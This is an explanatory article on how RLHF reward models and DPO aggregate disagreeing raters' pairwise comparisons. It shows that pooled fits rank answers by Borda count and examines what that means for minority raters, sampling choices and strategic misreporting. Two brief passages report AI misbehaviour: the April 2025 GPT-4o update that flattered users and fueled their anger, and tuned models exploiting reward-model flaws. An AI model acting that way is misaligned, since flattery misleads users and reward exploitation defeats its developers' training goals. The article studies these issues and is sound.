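# How reward models combine the preferences of different raters, and whether larger rater pools protect minorities

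## From many raters' comparisons to one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict text will often answer a question badly even when it could answer it well. To correct this, developers pay raters (also called annotators or labelers) to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any answer. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

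A standard reward model gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree about which answer is better, so fitting the model resolves their disagreements by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

### One comparison, followed through the pipeline

Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater chose the second.

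Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The reward model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to each answer, and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the choices in the data as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, minimizing this loss over all $n$ comparisons:

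$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting a reward model to comparisons as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding ten points to every answer's score does not change it, and a score on its own has no meaning.

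In practice the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, which lets it score answers no rater saw. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected more comparisons per sitting by having raters rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

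The last stage needs no raters at all. Ouyang's team ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels: the language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. Left unchecked, this process tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model $\pi$ has moved from the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

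$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how close the tuned model stays to the starting model. In the exact solution to this problem, the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that an answer's score scales the starting model's probability of giving that answer.

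Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, takes a shortcut through the same formula. To solve it for an answer's reward, divide the tuned model's probability of giving that answer by the starting model's, take the logarithm and multiply by $\beta$. The reward equals this product plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

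$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

Developers can also train the language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model, by using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats raters the same way as reward modeling does, and a Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, warns that its outcome depends on who labels which pairs.

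### Where the rater disappears

For each comparison $i$, the loss contains only a prompt, a winner and a loser. It has no index for raters. A developer may well record who chose what, since it has to pay the raters, but the fit never uses that record. The result is a pooled reward model, which has one set of scores for everybody.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a choice but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". The rater's identity is their leading example, since the data arrive "combined anonymously". Let $u(a,z)$ be how much rater $z$ values answer $a$. The reward model never sees $u$. What reaches it is the average over raters,

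$$p(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big]$$

where $O$ is 1 if rater $z$ prefers $a$, 0 if the rater prefers $b$, and one half for a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a single score to such averages ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average rate of winning against the others.

Averaging loses the distinction between raters who disagree with each other and raters who are each unsure. If 70 of 100 raters firmly prefer answer A and 30 firmly prefer B, the data are the same on average as if all 100 were close to indifferent and each picked A seven times in ten. The loss also has the same minimum in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model was built for the second case, where each rater's wavering explains the split, but it fits the first just as well and doesn't show that 30 raters consistently preferred B.

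The prompt can still reveal some information about the rater. Raters for Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) wrote their own messages to the model and then judged the replies, so their conversations could contain clues about them. OpenAI's raters mostly judged answers to prompts that its customers had written, so the text gives little information about the rater.

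### What makes a minority, and what counts as influence

In reward modeling, a minority is a group of raters who rank some answers differently from most other raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers say they would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

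In that story preferences split by income, but preferences often don't follow demographic lines. Rich and poor students may agree on how to fix a comma splice. A rater who wants blunt medical answers without disclaimers may belong to a minority that the census doesn't record. The same person can be in the majority on one prompt and in the minority on the next, and a group can make up a small share of the raters but a large share of the users. A rater pool that matches the census may therefore still not match the population's preferences.

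"Influence" is equally ambiguous. In the earlier example, 70 raters prefer A, 30 prefer B, and each compares the two answers once. The 30 are present in the data and make 30% of the comparisons. A developer who counts raters or publishes a demographic table is reporting presence.

The 30 dissenters do affect the scores. On this pair alone, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the observed 70%, which puts A ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ points. Without the dissenters, A's lead would have kept growing for as long as training ran, but A ranks higher either way. A group can shrink a gap in the learned rewards without changing their order, and the order determines which answer counts as best.

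The tuned model's answers depend on the KL penalty as well as the rewards. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With $\beta=1$, the formula for the tuned model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, exactly as the raters split. With the same raters and rewards but $\beta=0.1$, the ratio rises to nearly 4,800 to one, and people who prefer B will practically never see it. Conversely, a group may succeed in reordering two rewards without changing anything a user sees, if the starting model almost never produces either answer.

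On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding this behavior in check. OpenAI called this diagnosis an early one, and because it had changed several things at once, the clicks may be only part of the cause. Clicks also aren't pairwise comparisons, but the episode shows how much the relative weight of a source of feedback can matter.

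### Who the raters have been

The rater pools with published sizes are old and small. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with its members. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so that rater's choice went into the data and could not be outvoted. Where they did collect several opinions, raters agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the remaining 27% must be slips and near-ties, but the figure doesn't separate these from real differences in what people want.

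The hiring process had already narrowed the range of opinion among raters. The screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers on a labeling task, and the researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases. A person with unusual views on those cases was less likely to be hired.

Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out and 72.4% on those in the training data, so another contractor from the same source would have had preferences much like those of the existing ones. This is reassuring about overfitting to individuals but is weak evidence about minorities, because average accuracy over all prompts can stay high while the model mispredicts a small group's preferences on the few prompts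 where that group differs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that aligning a model to the average labeler may be undesirable, and suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority when the text especially affects them.

Headcount can mislead when a few raters supply most of the comparisons. In Anthropic's early data collection, Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The project went on to gather about 162,000 comparisons, with further raters from Upwork. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not select its workers for agreement, and its researchers and crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time. Raters could also say how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai's team used this only to drop the comparisons with the weakest preference, and counted the rest equally.

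Google's dialogue model of the same year had a somewhat larger pool for one task. *LaMDA* (2022) lists 116 people who annotated answers for safety, with 25-to-34-year-olds overrepresented, and acknowledges that the group may not reflect the model's users. They rated answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs.

Recent disclosures name the sources of preference data but give less detail about how many people supplied it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that workers from data work platforms help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its section on these workers does not give their number or their countries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, and adds that the company may train on chats where a user clicked a feedback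 button. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) likewise describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the signals the company trains on.

Some raters are now AI models, which can add thousands of comparisons without adding any people to the pool. The blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the later training of that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, used feedback from both humans and AI models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), a research paper, describes preference data in general as noisy and often based on language models' judgments.

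The pooled fit remains standard in the research literature. That October paper trains its reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The August 2026 book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the loss as the basis of the most common objective for reward models, but notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Outsiders can only guess how much of a current model's behavior comes from one pooled reward model. Anthropic's training summary does not describe what the company fits to its preference data, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 about combining many reward signals with different weights.

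A larger rater pool may not protect a minority, because the loss averages over however many people are in it. A minority's preferences can be in the data without changing the rewards or the model's answers. The reason to recruit more raters, perhaps thousands from more places, is that 40 contractors may not represent everyone who uses a model. An old political argument also favors a larger pool, James Madison's claim that a large republic guards against an oppressive majority better than a small one.

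## Why a pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count

Suppose raters compare three answers to a prompt about a political dispute. Answer A argues for the view that most of the raters hold, B sets out both views, and C is a refusal to answer. Of the raters, 60% rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. All pairs come up equally often, and every rater chooses according to their own ranking.

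The same 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each other answer head to head. But a pooled reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the highest score to B, the minority's favorite.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
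| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The table sets A's reward to zero because only differences between rewards matter. The rewards are in the same order as the total win rates, which is the order the Borda count gives. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule in the 18th century, and it is usually described as a points system. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Points match wins because a rater's first choice among three answers beats two others, and the second choice beats one. A gets two points from 60% of the raters, or 1.2 per rater. B gets one point from that 60% and two from the other 40%, or 1.4 per rater.

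B wins because of where the refusal sits in each ranking. The 60% of raters in the majority put A one place above B, while the 40% in the minority put B two places above A, with the refusal in between. Averaged over all raters, B gains 0.8 places on A from the minority and loses 0.6 from the majority.

### Matching predicted wins to observed wins

The result holds for any number of answers and any mix of raters. As before, $p(a,b)$ is the fraction of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $r$ is the fitted reward. Write $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of answers to a prompt. Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states that for any two answers,

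$$r(a)>r(b)\iff BC(a)>BC(b),\qquad BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{Y}}p(a,b)$$

The proof needs only the condition that holds at the minimum of the loss. For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-p(a,b)\log\sigma(r(a)-r(b))-p(b,a)\log\sigma(r(b)-r(a))$. Its slope as $r(a)$ changes is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))-p(a,b)$, which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. At the minimum, these slopes must add up to zero over all the answers that $a$ meets:

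$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the total win rate that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the total that the raters produced. In the example, the fitted rewards predict that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time. The observed rate is 60% for both pairs, so each prediction is wrong, but their sum, 1.2, is correct. The model also predicts that B beats C 82% of the time, although all raters prefer B. The rewards of three answers contain only two independent differences, so in general they can't reproduce three separate win rates, and the fit matches only each answer's total.

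What remains is to show that a larger total means a larger reward. Add one half to both sides of the equation, as if each answer also met itself and won half the time. The left side becomes $F(r(a))$, where

$$F(v)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\sigma\big(v-r(c)\big)$$

$F$ is the same function for every answer and always rises with $v$. So if B has more observed wins than A, $F(r(B))$ exceeds $F(r(A))$, and B's reward must be higher.

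Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction instead, and they include a small penalty on large scores (unrelated to the KL penalty). Without one, the loss may have no minimum. If all raters put C last, for instance, lowering C's score always reduces the loss. The penalty adds a term $\lambda v$ to $F$, but $F$ still rises with $v$, so the same argument works. They also tested the theorem on synthetic data in which raters agreed about most of the alternatives, but half of them loved the remaining ones and half saw no value in them. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and differed from the average of the raters' values. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had found a similar link between preference learning and Borda count in 2014, without considering differences between raters.

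The order of the rewards carries over to the tuned model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the later training as moving probability toward answers with higher Borda scores. The theorem determines which answer gains more, but not how much more. The Stanford chapter *Aggregation* makes the stronger claim that DPO raises each answer's probability in proportion to its Borda score. The example contradicts this, because B's total is only 1.17 times A's, but with $\beta=0.1$ a starting model that gave the two equally often would end up giving B about 21 times as often as A.

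### How the set of answers decides the winner

Without the refusal, raters compare only A and B, and A wins by 60 to 40. Adding C reverses this, although C is nobody's first choice and no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a requirement from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. According to *Aggregation*, Borda count does meet a weaker requirement. The winner can't switch from one answer to another as long as every rater keeps the two in the same order with the same number of answers between them.

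Developers, though, control how many answers come between. Suppose they include $k$ refusals with different wording, and the raters rank them all where C was. A majority rater still puts A one place above B, but a minority rater now puts B $k+1$ places above A. If the minority's share is $s$, B wins when

$$s(k+1)>1-s,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>\frac{1}{k+2}$$

To put B first, the minority needs more than $1/(k+2)$ of the raters, where $k+2$ is the number of answers in the comparison. That means more than a third with one refusal, more than 10% with eight, and more than 1% with 98. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers at a time. If seven of the nine were refusals, a minority of just over 11% would be enough.

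The formula doesn't include the number of raters, so ten raters and ten thousand produce the same winner if the same share of each group holds each preference and there is enough data to measure those shares. Adding a few more refusals to the answers being compared, however, can change the winner. A developer who wants to know whose preferences will prevail may therefore learn more from a list of the compared answers than from the number of raters.

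The extra answers help whichever group ranks the other group's favorite below them, so Borda count does not protect minorities in general. Suppose instead that A's supporters prefer a refusal to B, while B's supporters rank A second. Then B wins only if its supporters make up more than $(k+1)/(k+2)$ of the raters, which is two-thirds with one refusal and 90% with eight. A minority that prefers B but finds A acceptable loses by more than it would in a straight vote.

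Public leaderboards for language models have a related weakness, since many of them also fit Bradley-Terry scores to people's choices between two answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that a developer who chooses strategically which models to enter could raise a model by as many as 15 places under standard Borda count. A variant that gives $1/r$ points to the model in place $r$ of a voter's ranking cuts the largest gain to 8 places. It puts less weight on the lower places, where extra entries have most of their effect, but it requires a full ranking from each voter. These figures are for contests between models, so they don't measure how far a reward model would move.

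### When pairs come up unevenly

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any answer any score. With limited data, A can come out ahead of B by chance. In the example, A's observed total exceeds B's about 24% of the time with ten comparisons per pair, each by a different randomly chosen rater. With a hundred per pair, this falls to about 3%, because observed win rates tend to get closer to the true ones as data accumulate.

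No amount of data removes the effect of uneven sampling. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the theorem to cases where some answers turn up more often than others. Let $\mathcal{D}(c)$ be the chance that a sampled answer is $c$. The fit then ranks answers by a weighted Borda count,

$$\sum_{c}\mathcal{D}(c)\,p(a,c)$$

so that frequent opponents count for more. They prove this for DPO, and note that it applies to reward modeling too.

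Suppose A and B appear equally often in the running example. A beats B in their direct comparison, but B beats the refusal more reliably than A does. B ranks above A only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and below a fifth, A wins. Developers usually sample the answers from the model they are about to tune, so a model that often refuses gives raters more refusals to compare, which helps B even though the raters and their opinions are the same.

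A much smaller shift can be enough. In one of Shirali and colleagues' constructed examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and neither ranks a third answer first. Raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with infinite data. The first two answers were nearly tied to begin with, so the example doesn't show that such reversals are common.

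Shirali's team also analyzed a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The team treated the four possible replies, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as competing answers and used a model of choice to infer how Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. Under uniform sampling, the third reply had the highest Borda count, although it was no group's first choice. When the team moved a fifth of the sampling probability between replies, a different reply had the highest count. Each person gave only one reply, so the rankings depend partly on the assumed model of choice, but the underlying preferences are less artificial than those in a constructed example.

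The weighted Borda count result applies only when the two answers in a pair are drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$. If developers choose the pairs, for example by always comparing long answers with short ones, each answer is compared with a different mix of answers. The increasing function $F$ then differs between answers, so a higher total no longer guarantees a higher reward.

The assignment of raters to pairs can have the same effect. The theorem assumes that every pair goes to the same mix of raters. Suppose the schedule happens to send comparisons between A and C only to majority raters, while the other pairs get the usual mix. A's total rises from 1.2 to 1.6, B's stays at 1.4, and A wins. A table showing that the minority makes up 40% of the pool would not reveal this.

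### When the reward function cannot express every ranking

In the proof, each answer's reward could change independently of the others. A real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes the scores of similar answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a strict version of this constraint, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them.

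They judge the fit by two axioms from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires the final ranking to place one answer above another whenever every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fit to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward function can produce it. Borda count fails the majority axiom in the running example, where the majority's ranking is A, B, C. It does satisfy Pareto optimality. In the example, all raters prefer B to C, and B scores higher.

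Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward function can fail both axioms when it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a broad class of other convex losses. This can happen even when each rater supplies a complete ranking and every pair is compared equally often, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

The proof uses answers with two features. Three main answers have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. A majority ranks the main answers in that order, and a minority ranks them in reverse. But everyone agrees that the copy of the answer at (0, 0), which has the features $(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$, is slightly better than the original. The copy is slightly lower on the first feature and higher by a smaller amount on the second.

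To fit the comparisons among the main answers, the model gives the first feature a positive weight $\theta_1$. The original's reward is zero, and the copy's is $-\varepsilon\theta_1+\delta\varepsilon\theta_2$, where $\theta_2$ is the weight on the second feature. For a small enough $\delta$, the copy's reward is negative, so the model ranks the original above the copy even though every rater prefers the copy. Reversing this ranking would require changing weights that all the other comparisons depend on, which would raise the loss on those comparisons by more than it lowered the loss on this one.

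A preference that only a minority holds is at least as vulnerable to this kind of error. It is less clear how often the error happens in practice, because developers usually train the layers that produce the features along with the final layer, which makes a real reward model far more flexible than the linear one. The result applies most directly when they freeze those layers. Ge and colleagues describe their findings as theoretical and don't claim that their proposed methods outperform existing ones.

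One such method that satisfies both axioms starts from Copeland's rule, which scores each answer by how many other answers a majority ranks below it. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear function can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the running example, if the features allow it, A comes first and the minority loses the advantage that Borda count gave it.

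### How the majority can win by misreporting

The 60% who prefer A can also get it ranked first by falsely reporting that they prefer C, the refusal, to B. Their reported order is then A, C, B, although every rater in the example prefers B to C. The false reports leave A's total at 1.2, cut B's from 1.4 to 0.8 and raise C's from 0.4 to 1.0. The fitted rewards become about 0 for A, −0.27 for C and −0.54 for B.

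Only some of the majority need to lie. If a fraction $t$ of all raters misreports in this way, B's total falls to $1.4-t$, so A takes the lead once $t$ exceeds 0.2, which is a third of the majority. These raters only have to choose the refusal whenever it is compared with B, without ever submitting a false ranking, and a developer could easily mistake their choices for sincere dislike of B.

The minority can misreport too. It already ranks A last, so it can't push A down any further, but it can report C over B over A. If both groups misreport, C's total is 1.4, A's is 1.2 and B's is 0.4. The reward model then scores C, the refusal, highest, even though every rater considers it worse than B.

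Siththaranjan and colleagues say that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, citing the philosopher Michael Dummett's 1998 work on manipulating Borda counts. They base this on the theorem, not on observations of raters. Paid contractors may care little which answer wins, and InstructGPT's were screened partly for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, which gave them a reason not to stand out. To lie effectively, raters also need to know roughly how others will choose and which answers the developer will include. People who will later use the model have more to gain from lying, especially if they can organize.

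Replacing Borda count would not remove the incentive to misreport. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result also covered in *Aggregation*, shows that any deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences. Rules differ in how easy a useful lie is to find, and under Borda count the obvious one is to rank your favorite's main rival last.

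### When pooled training does follow majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward modeling has worked so well, despite breaking such basic majority axioms, because the data developers collect are more favorable than the theory assumes. Labels cost money, so a given pair of answers usually goes to one rater, and the observed win rate on that pair can then only be 0 or 1.

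Under this assumption, an answer's total win rate is the number of other answers it beat. An answer that beat all the others has the largest possible total, so the fit ranks it first. If the labels form a consistent ranking, each answer's total is one lower than that of the answer ranked above it, and the fit reproduces the ranking. Xiao's team concludes that standard training respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners when each pair has exactly one label. Standard training can still fail Pareto optimality. If the labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, all three answers get equal rewards, even though the only rater who compared A with B preferred A.

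The proof is sound, but its "majority" is a majority of recorded labels, and each pair has only one person's label. If a separate, randomly drawn rater labels each pair in the running example, A wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.6\times0.6$, so it comes first 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and the other 24% of draws produce a cycle that leaves all three answers tied. A therefore comes first less often than B, even though 60% of raters prefer A to each alternative. If one randomly drawn rater ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's raters did, that person's favorite wins, so A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%.

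Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labeling budgets. They suggest that developers who can afford several labels per pair train only on the majority's choice, which would rank A first in the example.

The guarantee also assumes that the model fits each prompt separately. A reward model learns from many thousands of prompts at once, and it's useful because it applies what it learns from some prompts to others. Suppose there are a thousand prompts about similar disputes, each with its own versions of A, B and C and one randomly chosen rater per pair. On any one prompt, A either beat B or lost to it. But if the model can't tell from the text which kind of rater made each choice, and scores similar answers alike, it in effect fits averages over the thousand prompts. Those averages are close to 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and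 100% for B over C, so B gets the highest score again.

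## What comparisons reveal about how strongly a minority cares

In the examples so far, raters chose according to fixed rankings, so a slight preference counted as much as a serious need. The Pell Grant example shows what this can cost. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the admissions chatbot's users might come from high-income families. To put illustrative numbers on the rest of their story, suppose that each of these users loses 0.1 units of utility when an answer includes information about the grant, and that each of the other 20% gains 1. Including the information then changes average utility by

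$$0.2\times 1-0.8\times 0.1=+0.12$$

so users are better off with it on average. But if raters always pick the answer they value more, 80% of comparisons go against the information, and the pooled reward model gives a higher score to the answer that leaves it out.

### How noisy choices record strength of preference

Real raters are less consistent. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities, and picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$. The sharpness $\beta$, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, sets how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. Their choices are close to coin flips when $\beta$ is near zero, and errors disappear as it grows.

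| Sharpness | Low-income raters choosing the aid information | High-income raters choosing it | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 73.1% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
| $\beta=5$ | 99.3% | 37.8% | 50.1% |
| $\beta=10$ | over 99.9% | 26.9% | 41.5% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The information wins at $\beta=1$, roughly ties at 5 and loses at 10, although nobody's utilities have changed.

The result depends on how far each group's choices depart from an even split. At $\beta=1$, low-income raters are 23.1 percentage points above 50% and high-income raters are 2.5 points below it. This ratio of about nine is close to the tenfold difference in how much the information matters to the two groups. Since high-income raters are four times as numerous, the information wins as long as the ratio is above four. At $\beta=10$, low-income raters choose the information almost every time, which puts them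 about 50 points above an even split, the maximum possible. High-income raters are now 23.1 points below it, so the ratio is only about two and the information loses.

For small $\beta$, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the information's win rate is roughly $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{4}\times 0.12$. The amount by which it exceeds one half is therefore roughly proportional to the difference in average utility, 0.12. With a larger $\beta$, raters reach the flat part of the curve, where doubling someone's gain barely changes what they choose.

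Noisier choices require more comparisons, though. At $\beta=1$, a developer needs about 1,450 comparisons before the information's lead is twice its standard error. At $\beta=0.1$, the lead shrinks to 0.3 percentage points and the developer needs about 110,000.

More noise can also correct a ranking of several answers. Shirali and colleagues show this with the same two groups they used to show that sampling a third answer more often can reverse a ranking. One group values the three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. If all three are sampled equally often and $\beta=1$, DPO ranks the first answer above the second. Halving the sharpness reverses that order, and the ranking then matches average utility.

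But errors measure strength of preference only if all raters have the same $\beta$. Choices depend on the product of $\beta$ and the utility difference, so a rater who cares a lot can look the same as one who is careful. Suppose low-income raters know less about college applications and choose with $\beta=1$, while high-income raters choose with $\beta=5$. Raters then choose the information in only 44.8% of comparisons, even though low-income students need it as much as before.

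### When the pooled ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled ranking always matches average utility. If $\bar u(a)$ is the average utility of answer $a$, then $\epsilon(a)=u(a,z)-\bar u(a)$ is how far a randomly drawn rater $z$ departs from that average. Their Theorem 3.2 requires these departures to be independent across answers and to have the same distribution for every answer. The difference between two departures must also be able to fall arbitrarily close to zero, as it can with normal and uniform distributions.

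Under this condition, if one answer has a higher average than another, it beats any third answer at least as often as the other does. It also wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two, so it has the higher Borda count.

Individual quirks of taste may meet the condition, but a need specific to a minority generally doesn't. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the information out gives everyone a utility of zero, so everyone is at the average. Including it puts 80% of users 0.22 below the average and the other 20% 0.88 above it.

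The pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority preference on every pair matches the averages. In an example from the same paper, 60% of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities also prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. But B has the highest Borda count because, as in the earlier example with the refusal, more raters prefer it to C than prefer A to C. The pooled reward model therefore ranks B above A, as the 40% who value A at 0 do, even though most raters prefer A and its average utility is higher.

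Proposition 3.5 in the paper explains what happens to strong preferences. It rewrites the Borda count as

$$BC(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $F_z(v)$ is the fraction of answers that rater $z$ values below $v$, with ties counting as half. Average utility is $\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$, so the only difference is that Borda count first replaces each utility with its percentile among that rater's own utilities.

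If a rater's utilities are roughly normal, an answer two standard deviations above the rater's mean is at the 98th percentile. An answer four standard deviations above the mean is even more valuable to the rater, but it ranks only about two percentile points higher. Percentiles also compress the differences between answers that a rater strongly dislikes. A student who could not attend college without the grant may therefore add hardly more to the Borda count than one who finds the information quite useful.

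This compression also limits how much anyone can gain by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose 5% of users gain 3 units from answers that demean a religious group, and everyone else loses 0.1. Average utility rises by 0.055, so a model trained to maximize it would give those answers. If raters made no errors, Borda count would rank a civil answer above a demeaning one in a direct comparison.

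Shirali and colleagues nevertheless defend average utility as a target for training one model for everybody. Comparisons can reveal differences between a person's utilities but not where that person's scale starts. Adding five to every utility in one group changes neither the group's choices nor how options rank by average utility. The same shift could change the result of a rule based on which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

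### Why comparisons alone cannot settle the question

No algorithm can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.4 by describing two populations that produce identical data. In both, everyone values answer A at 0. In the first population, answer B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Raters who make no errors choose B over A half the time in both populations, so any algorithm must give both the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

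Noisy choices don't remove the problem in general. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same impossibility holds for any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry, and credit Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with an earlier proof for the Bradley-Terry case. In the Pell Grant example at $\beta=5$, the information wins 50.07% of comparisons. If the interests were reversed, so that 20% of users lost 1 and the other 80% gained 0.1015, the win rate would be the same, but the information would lower average utility by about 0.12.

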